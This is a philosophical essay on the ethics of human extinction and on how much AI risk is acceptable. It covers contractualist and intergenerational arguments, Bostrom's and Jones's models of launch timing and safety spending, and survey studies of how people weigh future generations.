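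Every view that weighs different kinds of value has this problem. Nobody can say exactly how much liberty is worth a life, yet both matter. Still, the objection exposes a gap, because without even a rough figure we can't tell how much risk to humanity the living may take for their own benefit.

If humanity matters because of its reason, art and science, artificial intelligence with the same abilities might preserve everything of value after the last human dies. Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and Toby Ord would include any new moral agents we create. Derek Shiller argues that if artificial beings would live much better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction to make room for them. Finneron-Burns resists this by including human bodies in the definition of humanity. She borrows Bernard Williams's idea that something can matter from our point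 of view even if it doesn't matter from the point of view of the universe, and suggests that we care about our own kind. This is a natural reply, but it makes the value of human survival depend partly on the attachments of people who already exist.

Frick's own reason against extinction does not depend on anyone's stake. We could appoint a trustee for humanity, as we do for a cathedral, but she would be protecting something valuable rather than representing someone with a stake, so we couldn't use the proportionality principle to decide how many votes to give her.

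### How much the living need successors

In *The Afterlife*, Samuel Scheffler (2012) starts from those attachments. He uses "afterlife" to mean the survival of other people after we die. He asks us to imagine that we will live out our normal lives, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. He also borrows P. D. James's story of a world in which no more children are born. Nobody in that world dies early, so anything the living lose is something other than years of life.

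Scheffler conjectures that people in either situation would lose confidence in the value of much of what they do and become emotionally detached from it. Projects that may not succeed until far in the future are among the most vulnerable, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019). Cancer research is one example, since a cure might come too late to help anyone. Scheffler thinks the effect would extend well beyond such projects, because valuing something usually involves wanting it to last.

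If having no successors would make living people's own lives worse, they have a stake in avoiding extinction, and that stake can change the result of a vote. In an earlier example, people with 40 years left could each gain five more by becoming the last generation, and if the unborn had no stake, they would all vote to do so. But if having no successors reduced the value of each remaining year by more than a ninth, 45 such years would be worth less than 40 ordinary ones, and the living would have a stake in refusing. Their lives must actually go worse, since Brighouse and Fleurbaey don't count strong feelings about the future as stakes.

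Friendship, music and caring for the sick don't obviously need a distant future, and people who lost some projects could take up others. James's narrator finds that without posterity all pleasures seem pathetic, which is surely too strong. We already know that our species will not last for ever, and few of us find this demoralising. On Scheffler's argument, then, the living have a stake in having successors for some time after them, perhaps for centuries, but hardly in human history continuing for a billion years.

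Scheffler's argument also works less well for a sudden catastrophe. If an AI system killed everyone without warning, nobody would live through the despair he describes. The cancer researcher's work would still come to nothing. If that is bad for her even though she never learns of it, she has more at stake than the years of life she would lose, but if only experiences count, she does not.

Toby Handfield expects attachments of this kind to provide the main reasons for prolonging the species, and thinks that impartial reasons will probably end up favouring extinction. The last few generations might then face a tragic conflict between their loyalties and an impartial duty to bring humanity to an end. But in later work that Fanciullo discusses, Scheffler holds that we also have reasons to sustain the chain of generations that don't depend on how we feel about it. These reasons resemble Frick's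 in that they add nothing to anyone's stake.

### What the living could reject

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She accepts only the last two, for reasons she also sets out at length in her doctoral thesis.

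In her thesis *What We Owe to Future People*, Finneron-Burns (2015) relies on T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. For Scanlon, the grounds for rejecting a principle must be an individual's own reasons, so we can't add up many small complaints to defeat one large one, and they can't be purely impersonal. Finneron-Burns argues that people who never exist have no complaint, and that the loss of civilisation is a loss only if somebody is there to suffer it. This leaves the complaints of the living, who may object to being killed, to being sterilised against their will, or to watching their projects lose their point.

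Émile Torres would class this as an equivalence view, on which the wrongness of extinction depends entirely on how it happens. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) discusses extinction by a superintelligent AI system whose goals conflict with ours, and contrasts equivalence views with further-loss views, like Parfit's and Frick's, and with views that favour extinction. If such a system killed us violently, equivalence and further-loss views would both condemn it, so in practice they differ only in how strongly they condemn it.

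Under contractualism, a principle fails if one person has a stronger complaint against it than anyone has against the alternatives, so each living person's claim is closer to a veto than to a share of votes. This test is hard to apply to gambles. Suppose developing an AI system quickly would expose everyone to a 5% risk of death but produce a cure for a patient who will otherwise die. If we weight each complaint by the probability of the harm, the patient's complaint against delay is stronger than a healthy person's complaint against going ahead. If we ignore probabilities, a very small risk of killing someone is as objectionable as a large one, and ordinary activities such as driving are hard to justify.

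Beard and Kaczmarek argue against excluding possible people. They appeal to existential benefits, the benefits of being brought into existence, which Parfit accepted in his final paper. They ask why failing to do what would be good for a person shouldn't also be a ground for rejecting a principle. Finneron-Burns makes the serious objection that almost everything we do prevents somebody from existing, so their view would make almost everything wrong. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that we could give these claims less weight than those of existing people. That is coherent, but it brings back the stakes of the unborn, though with less weight, and they admit that nothing in their argument would force a contractualist to accept it.

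The hardest case for Finneron-Burns is one in which everyone freely chooses not to have children. If the choice were unanimous and harmed nobody, she would not consider it wrong, though she allows that it might be bad in some impersonal way that contractualism doesn't cover. She struggles to imagine a real policy that would meet these conditions. No AI company could meet them by training a dangerous system, since most of the people at risk have not agreed to the risk.

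### What we owe the dead

In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard argue that even an extinction that everyone alive agreed to would wrong the people who gave up life, limb or livelihood for posterity. In their main example, Michael gives part of his liver to Jeff, a stranger, and shortens his own life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Most of us would say that Jeff has wronged Michael by wasting the sacrifice. If humanity ended now, we would similarly make our ancestors' sacrifices less worthwhile than they could have been.

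Finneron-Burns replies that Jeff's kind of betrayal requires an agreement, and we never made one with our ancestors. If she gives her neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will pay for their children's education, and they buy a new kitchen, they haven't betrayed her trust. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, answer that the neighbours do betray her trust, but may be justified, because using the money as she hoped could be too great a sacrifice. They hold that a gift gives its recipients reasons even without a promise. They add that nobody has to make a greater sacrifice than the original one, and that the duty should broadly fit our own long-term interests.

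In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), Finneron-Burns also objects that they assume creating happy people benefits those people. They reply that the duty is owed to the dead, and that they need only the modest claim that such lives are good for the people who live them. As evidence for this claim, they point out that we are grateful to those who prevented a nuclear war in the past century, even though many of us would never have existed if the war had happened, and so can't be better off than we would have been.

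The argument gives stronger support for the claim that we owe our ancestors something than for the claim that we owe them an endless future. Many of them made sacrifices for their own children, or to win a particular war, and those sacrifices have already achieved much of their purpose. Kaczmarek and Beard reply that a sacrifice can always become more worthwhile. But if the duty never runs out, its weight must presumably decline as the benefits accumulate. Otherwise, Michael would have grounds to complain about every drink Jeff took, even if Jeff lived a long and happy life.

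Unlike Frick's reason, this one is owed to particular people, the dead. They have a stronger claim to votes than the unborn because they are necessary people, who have existed whichever option we choose. If events after a person's death can make her life go better or worse, she has a level of interests under both options, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem applies to her without any assumption about never existing. Trustees for the dead would then be entitled to votes, and since the dead far outnumber the living, even small stakes might add up to a majority, which few democrats would welcome. Kaczmarek and Beard can avoid this result by saying that we can wrong the dead without affecting how well their lives went. But then the complaint of the dead would limit what voters may do, as a right does, without entitling their trustees to votes.

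### Asking the living what is right

A vote that counts only interests leaves out the future achievements that extinction would prevent and the value of humanity itself. Tännsjö's alternative is for people to vote on what is morally right instead of what is best for them, which could let them take both into account. He left open what would make voters better than chance at finding the right answer.

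A decision about AI raises at least two questions. How likely a system is to kill everyone is a factual question, even if nobody knows the figure, but how much the loss of the future matters is a moral one. Tännsjö thinks the moral question also has a right answer. Someone who doubts this has no reason to treat agreement by a large majority as evidence of anything except how people feel.

Voters must also judge independently. In the earlier example, a majority of 101 voters was far more reliable than any one of them only because they made up their own minds. If they all follow one newspaper that has a 60% chance of being right, the majority also has a 60% chance of being right. Most people know about AI risk only from a few companies, experts and news outlets, so the opinions of a billion voters might contain little more information than those of a few dozen.

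One remedy is to ask fewer people and give them more time. When discussing who should draw up a constitution, Tännsjö suggests choosing 15 people at random and letting a majority of them select the founders. If each of 15 independent people has a 60% chance of being right, their majority is right about 79% of the time. If studying the evidence raised each person's chance to 70%, the figure would be 95%. Random selection would also keep a company's investors from volunteering in large numbers, but it wouldn't correct a bias that nearly all living people share.

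Another remedy is to give better judges more votes. Suppose one voter has a 90% chance of being right and the others each have a 60% chance. The odds that she is right are 9 to 1. If five of the others independently reach the same answer, the odds that they are right are about 7.6 to 1, and if six do, about 11.4 to 1. Anyone who wanted only the right answer would therefore let her outvote five of them but not six. This is close to Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. But somebody has to identify the good judges, and many of the people who know most about AI systems work for the companies that profit from them.

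In most fields, people learn to judge well by making mistakes. Schmidt and Barrett suggest that we may do more for the long run by making institutions better at experimenting and learning than by designing perfect ones now. That is sensible for schools, taxes, and AI accidents that people survive. But nobody can learn from having misjudged the risk of extinction, so voters would have to rely on smaller accidents and on arguments, and neither guarantees that they would do better than chance.

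Tännsjö's proposal also changes who gets to vote. If the aim is to find the right answer, the people of Jakarta have no claim to take part merely because a Californian company might kill them. A well-informed jury from a single city could do just as well. Tännsjö keeps the all-affected principle for decisions that weigh up interests, but a decision that risks extinction both weighs up interests and shapes the distant future.

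One could require a proposal to pass two votes, one weighted by each living person's stake in the outcome and another on whether the proposal is right. The first would protect the living from having their lives risked for somebody else's idea of the good. But if the living could each gain five years by becoming the last generation, and didn't mind having no successors, the proposal would pass the first vote unanimously. The outcome would then depend on the second vote, and every voter would have an incentive to answer it wrongly, because doing so would give them five more years of life.

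## Calculations of acceptable AI risk with and without future people

A superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any human, might offer people alive today much more than five extra years. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for such a system if only those people's interests mattered. This narrow focus is surprising because Bostrom's earlier rule of thumb was to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. But it is useful because we can add future people to the same model and see how much difference they make.

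### Forty years against 1,400

The simplest version is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. Someone who faced that risk every year would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

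(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The cutoff is 1 minus the ratio of the old life expectancy to the new one, so it depends heavily on a cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the cutoff would be 33%. Making life better also raises the cutoff. If years after the launch were twice as good as years before it, the cutoff would be 98.6% with a cure for ageing and 67% with only the 20 added years.

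Bostrom thinks it is a mistake to compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, because a healthy person who refuses to play is safe. He compares people alive today to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone else now alive will die within decades.

### Choosing a date

Developers can delay launching an AI system while researchers make it safer. Suppose the risk from launching is 20% today and falls by a tenth of its value each year. If the system launches now, a person has an 80% chance of getting the long life. If it launches a year later, the launch has an 82% chance of succeeding, but she has about a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, so her overall chance is still almost exactly 80%. If the risk starts at 50%, waiting a year raises her chance from 50% to almost 54%, and she should keep waiting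 until the risk has fallen to about 19%, which takes 9.4 years.

Bostrom adds several complications to this model. The table shows the best delay when the risk falls by 10% a year, with each row keeping the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| Later years count less, by 3% a year | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 17.4 years |
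| Life is twice as good after the launch | None | None | 6.7 years | 12.8 years |
| Extra years have diminishing value | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 14.1 years |

Discounting matters more than the table suggests. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years today and 40 years are worth about 18, so the cutoff in the choice between now and never falls from 97% to 44%. Valuing each additional year less than the one before also favours caution. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, which suggests that they value the years they already expect more than the ones they might add.

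Very slow safety progress usually favours launching early because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress also favours it because the system is soon safe. Delays are longest when the initial risk is high and progress falls between these extremes. For a risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, Bostrom's table gives a delay of 14.3 years. In the discussion below the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter who reprogrammed the model found that the delay should be about 31.4 years.

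Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the finished system to study. In one scenario, the risk falls by 70% a year for about four months, by 25% over the following year, and by 5% a year after that. With an initial risk of 20%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, ending when the rate drops to 5%. This is the basis for Bostrom's slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the system quickly and then pausing briefly before releasing it fully. If other medical advances made ageing less deadly, a longer wait would be acceptable.

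The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving priority to the worst-off generally favours an earlier launch. One exception is the view that a life is more or less complete at about seventy, which favours a later launch because the old have already had their share and the young have the most to lose. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that extra years seem less valuable after seventy mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness.

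Bostrom says the models don't support any particular policy on their own. They leave out future generations and assume that somebody can choose the launch date. A real pause might come too early, drive research into secret military projects, or turn into a permanent ban. Bostrom also advises readers not to fixate on the exact numbers.

### Objections from readers

In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström worries that policymakers will treat Bostrom's paper as a guide anyway. He objects that it leaves out both future people and the wishes of living people who care about them. Bostrom considers people's concern for their relatives but argues that it roughly cancels out, since grandparents would wait for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren would hurry for their grandparents'. That may be right about families, but it doesn't cover Häggström's concern for later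 generations, because people who haven't been born can't return it.

Häggström also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched a superintelligence. Jan Kulveit, commenting on the paper, objected that the surgery comparison leaves the decision to a social planner instead of the patient. Bostrom replied that one can work out what is good for people without settling who should decide. I think this is correct, but it means that the calculation doesn't give a company the right to make the decision, even if a trustee might use it to choose how to vote on someone's behalf.

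Another commenter, habryka, argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on slim hopes of immortality. In the simple model, a medieval king with 40 years left should have staked everyone's life on an elixir with a 3% chance of giving them all 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be one part of a more complicated view and so is worth exploring. He added that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity ends.

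According to a footnote in the paper, the risk can be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. The simple model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, if survivors live for 1,400 years in either case. A commenter observed that almost everyone would find the certain death of 97% of people monstrous, and that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think a 97% chance of extinction is worse still, since it would probably leave no one to have descendants. Bostrom replied that the 97% figure concerns only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He also suggested that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same.

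Readers also called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary. Bostrom agreed somewhat, but said his fuller models would not always favour an immediate launch even if people could live for a billion years. Others thought he had ignored outcomes worse than death. If one failure in ten led to 1,400 years of misery, as bad as the hoped-for years are good, the simple cutoff would fall from 97% to 88%.

### Adding future people

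Suppose the risk is 10%, and we can either launch now or wait until the risk has disappeared, by which time everyone now alive will be dead. Launching now gives each living person 0.9 × 1,400 − 40 = 1,220 additional expected years, or 9.76 trillion years for eight billion people. Waiting raises the chance that humanity has a future from 90% to 100%. If that future would contain the same number of people, with lives of the same length, under either option, waiting adds a tenth of all their years in expectation.

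The interests of living and future people balance when the future contains 97.6 trillion years of life. That is about 1.4 trillion lives of 70 years, or 70 billion lives of 1,400 years. If the future is larger, the interests of future people outweigh those of the living. For other risks, the highest acceptable level depends on the size of the future as follows.

| Future lives | Highest acceptable risk, if they last 70 years | If they last 1,400 years |
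|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 97% |
| 80 billion | 65% | 9% |
| 1.4 trillion | 10% | 0.6% |
| 100 trillion | 0.16% | 0.008% |

In an earlier example, 80 billion future people with 70 years each had almost 95% of the votes. Here they only lower the cutoff for acceptable risk to 65%, because each living person now stands to gain up to 1,360 years instead of losing 40. If superintelligence would extend the lives of the living to only 60 years, each would gain just 14 expected years at a 10% risk of extinction. The same risk to 16 billion future lives of 70 years each would be enough to offset that gain.

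These calculations assume that never existing is a loss, or at least that added lives make the world better. If neither is true, the first row applies however many people might follow. The calculations also assume that launching now wouldn't lengthen the lives of future people. Suppose instead that ten billion people are born during the wait and live for 70 years, but would have lived for 1,400 years after a successful early launch. Waiting would deprive each of them of 1,190 expected years, or 11.9 trillion years in total. The number of later lives needed to justify waiting would more than double.

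The least realistic assumption is that we must choose between launching now and waiting until everyone now alive has died. If the risk starts at 10% and falls steadily, the best delay is usually somewhere in between.

| Future lives of 70 years | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | 1.6 years |
| 1.4 trillion | 18 years | 5 years |
| 100 trillion | 70 years | 11 years |

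Even an enormous future doesn't justify a very long delay when safety research is going well, because the remaining risk soon becomes tiny. But if the risk fell by only 1% a year and there could be 100 trillion future people, it would always be better to wait another year, because the living, who have the most to gain from launching, would die off faster than the risk shrank.

Waiting also exposes humanity to other dangers. In a model by Binder that Bostrom describes, the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would remove no more risk than other dangers would add that year. If those dangers have a 0.1% chance per year of ending humanity, and the AI risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is after about 22 years. The size of the future doesn't change this result, so the 70-year delay in the table is best only if humanity is almost perfectly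 safe from other dangers while it waits.

People could choose to delay launching AI for the sake of future generations even if they don't think the unborn have a stake in the decision. The commenter who reprogrammed Bostrom's model asked how long the living would wait if they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy to protect future generations. If the risk of extinction started at 20% and fell by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. The risk at launch would then be about 6% instead of 19%, and they would still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

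### Discounting the future

Discounting at 3% a year can almost eliminate the influence of future people. If ten billion people were alive at every moment from now on, forever, their total years of life would be worth only 333 billion years today, and a 10% risk to them would be an expected loss of 33 billion. The living would gain 89 billion discounted years from launching now, which is more than that loss even though the future is infinite.

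Preferring to have good years sooner in one's own life is very different from counting someone born in 500 years as less than a millionth of a person. The British radiation guidelines that the physicist Adrian Kent cites require at least as much protection for people living at any future time as for people alive now. One can still discount future lives for the chance that they never happen, but if that chance comes from extinction, the calculation already includes it, and discounting for it would count it twice.

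The risk of extinction can also make people less patient. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, model someone who discounts the future only because people might not live to see it. A selfish person treats her own death and everyone's alike. If she has a 2.5% chance of dying each year from ordinary causes, and humanity has a 0.1% chance of ending, she discounts the future at about 2.6% a year. Someone who cares about her descendants as much as herself can ignore her own mortality if the family replaces each member who dies, so she discounts at only 0.1%. But extinction would kill her descendants too, so if its yearly risk rises to 1%, her discount rate rises tenfold to 1%, while the selfish person's rises only to about 3.5%.

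Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who recognise a greater danger of extinction may have less incentive to invest in preventing it, because they expect less of a future to protect. They make an exception for measures that people believe will reduce the danger. This exception covers many of the important decisions in AI policy. A higher risk is a reason to spend less on a project whose benefits would come in fifty years, but it may be a reason to spend more on removing the risk itself. The disincentive to prevent extinction is most serious when the danger will return every year whatever we do.

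### When future people share the benefits

In Bostrom's model, the living gain most from an early launch. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones considers a benefit that everyone shares. He supposes that using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. If humanity survives, the higher standard of living lasts for ever.

If each additional year of using AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk of losing everything, continuing is worthwhile for now. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is currently worth about six times a year's consumption, so the risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the gain. But as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's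 consumption, because the risk then equals the gain.

When that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption is equally valuable (log utility), they should continue for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls faster, with a standard risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with 57% more consumption and a total risk of 4%. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, they shouldn't start at all in either case. *'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to include pauses, and a 2025 correction shows that pausing is worthwhile in some cases.

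The number of people doesn't affect the acceptable level of risk in Jones's model. A trillion future people would lose their lives if humanity died out, but the same trillion would be richer if it survived, so the loss and the gain grow by the same factor, which cancels out. The discount rate cancels out for the same reason.

Jones finds that much larger risks from AI can be justified if it also reduces mortality, because extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra consumption does. This holds even if we give a lot of weight to the distant future, provided that future people benefit too. So the number of future people matters when they share the risk but not the benefit. They may benefit little from hurrying if humanity could get the same medicines and wealth more safely a few decades later, because hurrying would then mostly help people who would otherwise die in the meantime.

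### How much the living should spend on safety

The case for spending money to reduce the risk depends less on future people. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones points out that US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger will arrive within two decades, that could justify spending about 5% of GDP every year, depending on how well the spending works.

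In Jones's main example, there is a 1% risk of extinction over the next ten years, and spending could eliminate at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of that avoidable risk. Even with these modest assumptions, and counting only people alive today, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year. If the risk is 0.5%, the best amount is 8.3%. Jones also tried many random combinations of assumptions. The best amount averaged above 8% and was at least 1% in most cases. The exceptions mostly combined a low risk with spending that did little to reduce it.

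Jones includes future generations by adding the value of their welfare to what the living stand to lose. According to an investment blog's post, *preventing the terminator scenario*, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk rises to 29.5% of GDP if we value our children and grandchildren. Giving them still more weight raises this amount less than proportionally, because each extra dollar prevents less risk than the one before. In the main example, multiplying what is at stake by ten raises the best amount from 15.8% to about 40% of GDP. Multiplying it by 20,000, roughly the ratio of the years in 100 trillion 70-year lives to the years the living have left, raises it to about 92%.

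Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments can't base their policy on the longtermist argument, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation, such as living on 8% of its income for a decade, which no electorate would accept. They think governments should instead use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. For example, a programme that reduced the chance of everyone dying by one in ten thousand would save about 34,000 American lives on average. If each life is valued at $10 million, the programme would be worth $340 billion to the United States alone.

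This is a strong practical argument because it doesn't require agreement on whether the unborn lose anything by never existing. It works best for measures that cost the living only money. A long delay in developing AI could deprive them of the chance of a much longer life, and then ordinary cost-benefit analysis may favour going ahead.

### A risk with little to gain

Physicists faced a similar question about a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York. Some people feared that it might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists argued that the chance was below one in 50 million over ten years, and called this safe. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2003, first circulated in 2000) points out that with six billion people alive, this limit allowed for up to 120 expected deaths. Nobody would have approved an experiment that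 was certain to kill 120 people. Kent stresses that the figure was only an upper limit, and that the true risk may well have been zero.

To find an acceptable limit, Kent starts from British rules for nuclear waste, which aim for less than a one in a million chance per year of an accident that might kill about five people. For an accident that would kill everyone, the same standard requires a risk far below 10<sup>−15</sup> a year. He then counts future people too. If ten billion people at a time live for a hundred years each over the next billion years, extinction would prevent 10<sup>17</sup> lives, ten million times the number it would end, so the limit falls to 10<sup>−22</sup> a year.

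Kent concedes that counting these lives raises the question of whose loss it is. He thinks both the possible people and the living would lose something, but finds difficulties with either answer. He also admits that his limits ignore an experiment's benefits, which might justify more risk. For comparison, he puts the annual chance of a ten-kilometre-wide asteroid hitting the Earth at about one in 100 million.

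The acceptable level of AI risk depends more on AI's benefits than on whether future people are counted. Kent's limit for living people alone is about fifteen orders of magnitude below Bostrom's 97%, and counting 10<sup>17</sup> future people lowers it by only seven more. The expert estimates of AI risk are far above both of Kent's limits. If AI offered no more benefit than a physics experiment, the risk to living people would therefore be enough reason to refuse it, and counting future people wouldn't change the decision.

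### Where future people change the advice

The two calculations disagree most clearly when the AI system is ready, safety research has slowed down, and people would die during a further delay. Suppose that a 10% risk remains and now falls by a twentieth each year. Waiting another year would reduce it to 9.5%, but each living person would lose about 23 expected years of life, mainly because some of them would die before the launch. Launching now is therefore better if only the years of living people count. Waiting becomes better if future people also count and there could be more than about 530 billion of them, each living for 70 years.

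Before that point, the two approaches often lead to the same decisions. When a few months of testing would remove much of the danger, the living have reason to wait for their own sake, and counting future people strengthens that reason. Both approaches also support refusing a risk that brings little benefit and funding safety work until the cost becomes severe. Anyone who wants concern for future people to change AI policy therefore has to defend delays in which some living people would die before a treatment that might have saved them arrives.

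## Surveys and experiments on how the living weigh future people

The living would have to accept any delay in AI that deprived some of them of a cure, so it matters how much they care about future people. Psychologists have studied this with surveys, and economists with games in which one group of players can take what would otherwise go to the next. Little of this research is about AI, but it gives some idea of how the living would vote and how people behave when asked to speak for those who aren't there.

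### Losing everyone against losing most people

Parfit guessed that most people would disagree with him about the war that kills everyone. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested his comparison in an online survey of 1,251 British people. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the smaller death toll from 99% to 80% so that recovery would seem plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Of those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst, only 23% then said that the difference between 80% dying and everyone dying was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying.

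So Parfit was right about the public, even though the new numbers made his own answer easier to accept. The last step here kills a quarter as many people as the first, compared with one ninety-ninth as many in his version.

Other participants saw variations. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In a third, participants read a reminder that humanity could have a long future unless it died out. In a fourth, they read that survivors would eventually build a world without war, crime or depression. Schubert and colleagues repeated the survey with 855 Americans, and used two of the versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table gives the percentage who found the last step worse.

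| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | | |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | | |
| Reminder of the long future | 50% | 39% | | |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people think mainly of the victims and tend to forget what would come afterwards. This explains why more people find the step from near-extinction to extinction worse for zebras than for humans. A short reminder about the future changes many answers, which suggests that the 23% figure for humans doesn't reflect a settled conviction.

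The 77% is harder to interpret. Only the version with the wonderful future mentioned that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so participants may have regretted the loss of future happy lives or, as Frick would, the loss of culture. The percentages also exclude people who ranked the outcomes differently, who were 17% of the British group that saw the original version and 34% of the Oxford group. Some of them may have thought it better for everyone to die than for a fifth of humanity to live on in a ruined world.

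### A priority, but seldom the first

People can think extinction is bad and still do little about it. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports four surveys in the United States and one in China, run between 2022 and 2024. Three of the five surveys included a question about whether extinction within a century would be good or bad. In those three, between 66% and 70% of participants said it would be bad, between 6% and 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither.

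When 185 Americans considered the subject on its own, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. Their median answer was that the world should spend 11% of its income on this, while they thought it already spent 2%. The 11% figure is not far below the roughly 16% that the economist Jones's model supports for a 1% risk over ten years, counting only people alive today.

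But when 251 other Americans ranked eight issues by importance, extinction came sixth on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above transport and car crashes. The standard deviation of extinction's rank was 2.7, compared with 2.3 if people had ranked the issues at random. Many people must therefore have put extinction near the top of the list and many others near the bottom.

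Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction was this century, and how likely it would have to be to deserve top priority. The median American answers were 5% and 30%, and the median Chinese answers were 15% and 40%. Among the 185 Americans, 71% named a threshold above their own estimate. Since 63% of the 185 had just agreed that extinction should already be the top priority, at least a third of the American sample contradicted themselves.

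Two experiments tried to make people's answers more consistent. In one, half of 1,000 Americans first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. This lowered their median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but they gave extinction no more priority over healthcare or education than the other half did. In the other, some of 568 Americans spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. Their priorities didn't change either, and their median estimate of the risk was 5%, compared with 12% among untrained participants. Calculations about the size of the future probably won't win many votes on their own, at least when voters spend only 15 minutes on them.

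These studies used fairly small samples of paid online volunteers. The questions that mentioned AI listed it alongside asteroids and engineered pandemics, and none included a benefit from accepting the risk. The results are therefore weak evidence of how people would vote on an AI system that might kill them or might cure their parents.

The surveys suggest that the unborn are only part of what people care about. The reasons against extinction that participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, a conference poster by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, reports that people preferred a longer future with fewer people alive at a time, such as a million at a time for 300,000 years, to a shorter one with more. Frick had used a similar comparison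 to argue against the total view, and the public seems to share his judgment.

### Do people accept the procreation asymmetry?

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) found in *Population ethical intuitions* that participants' judgments did not fit the asymmetry, which philosophers usually present as common sense. They asked 157 Americans to imagine a world of a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad, and then to add one person in perfect bliss or one in the worst imaginable suffering. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning no change, adding the happy person scored 5.06 and adding the unhappy person 3.08, about equally far from the middle. An earlier experiment by the economist Dean Spears asked about a couple deciding whether to have another child. By Caviola and colleagues' account, nearly 75% of participants thought that the child's happiness and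 suffering were both relevant, and only 15% thought that suffering alone was.

A commenter on *The psychology of population ethics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that people find it very hard to think about the added person alone, and may call a happy child good because the parents will be pleased. A second experiment by Caviola and colleagues partly answers this objection. They asked 369 Americans to rate adding someone either to a world of ten billion people or to an empty one, where there is nobody to please. Adding a happy person scored 4.74 in the populated world and 5.64 in the empty one, so concern for other people can't be the whole explanation.

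Stijn Bruers, who reviewed the research in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, has only weak confidence in the result. He expects people's views to depend on which populations they can choose between, and thinks they may lean towards the asymmetry when it helps them avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. The 1-to-7 scale is also too crude to express the view that suffering matters ten times as much as happiness.

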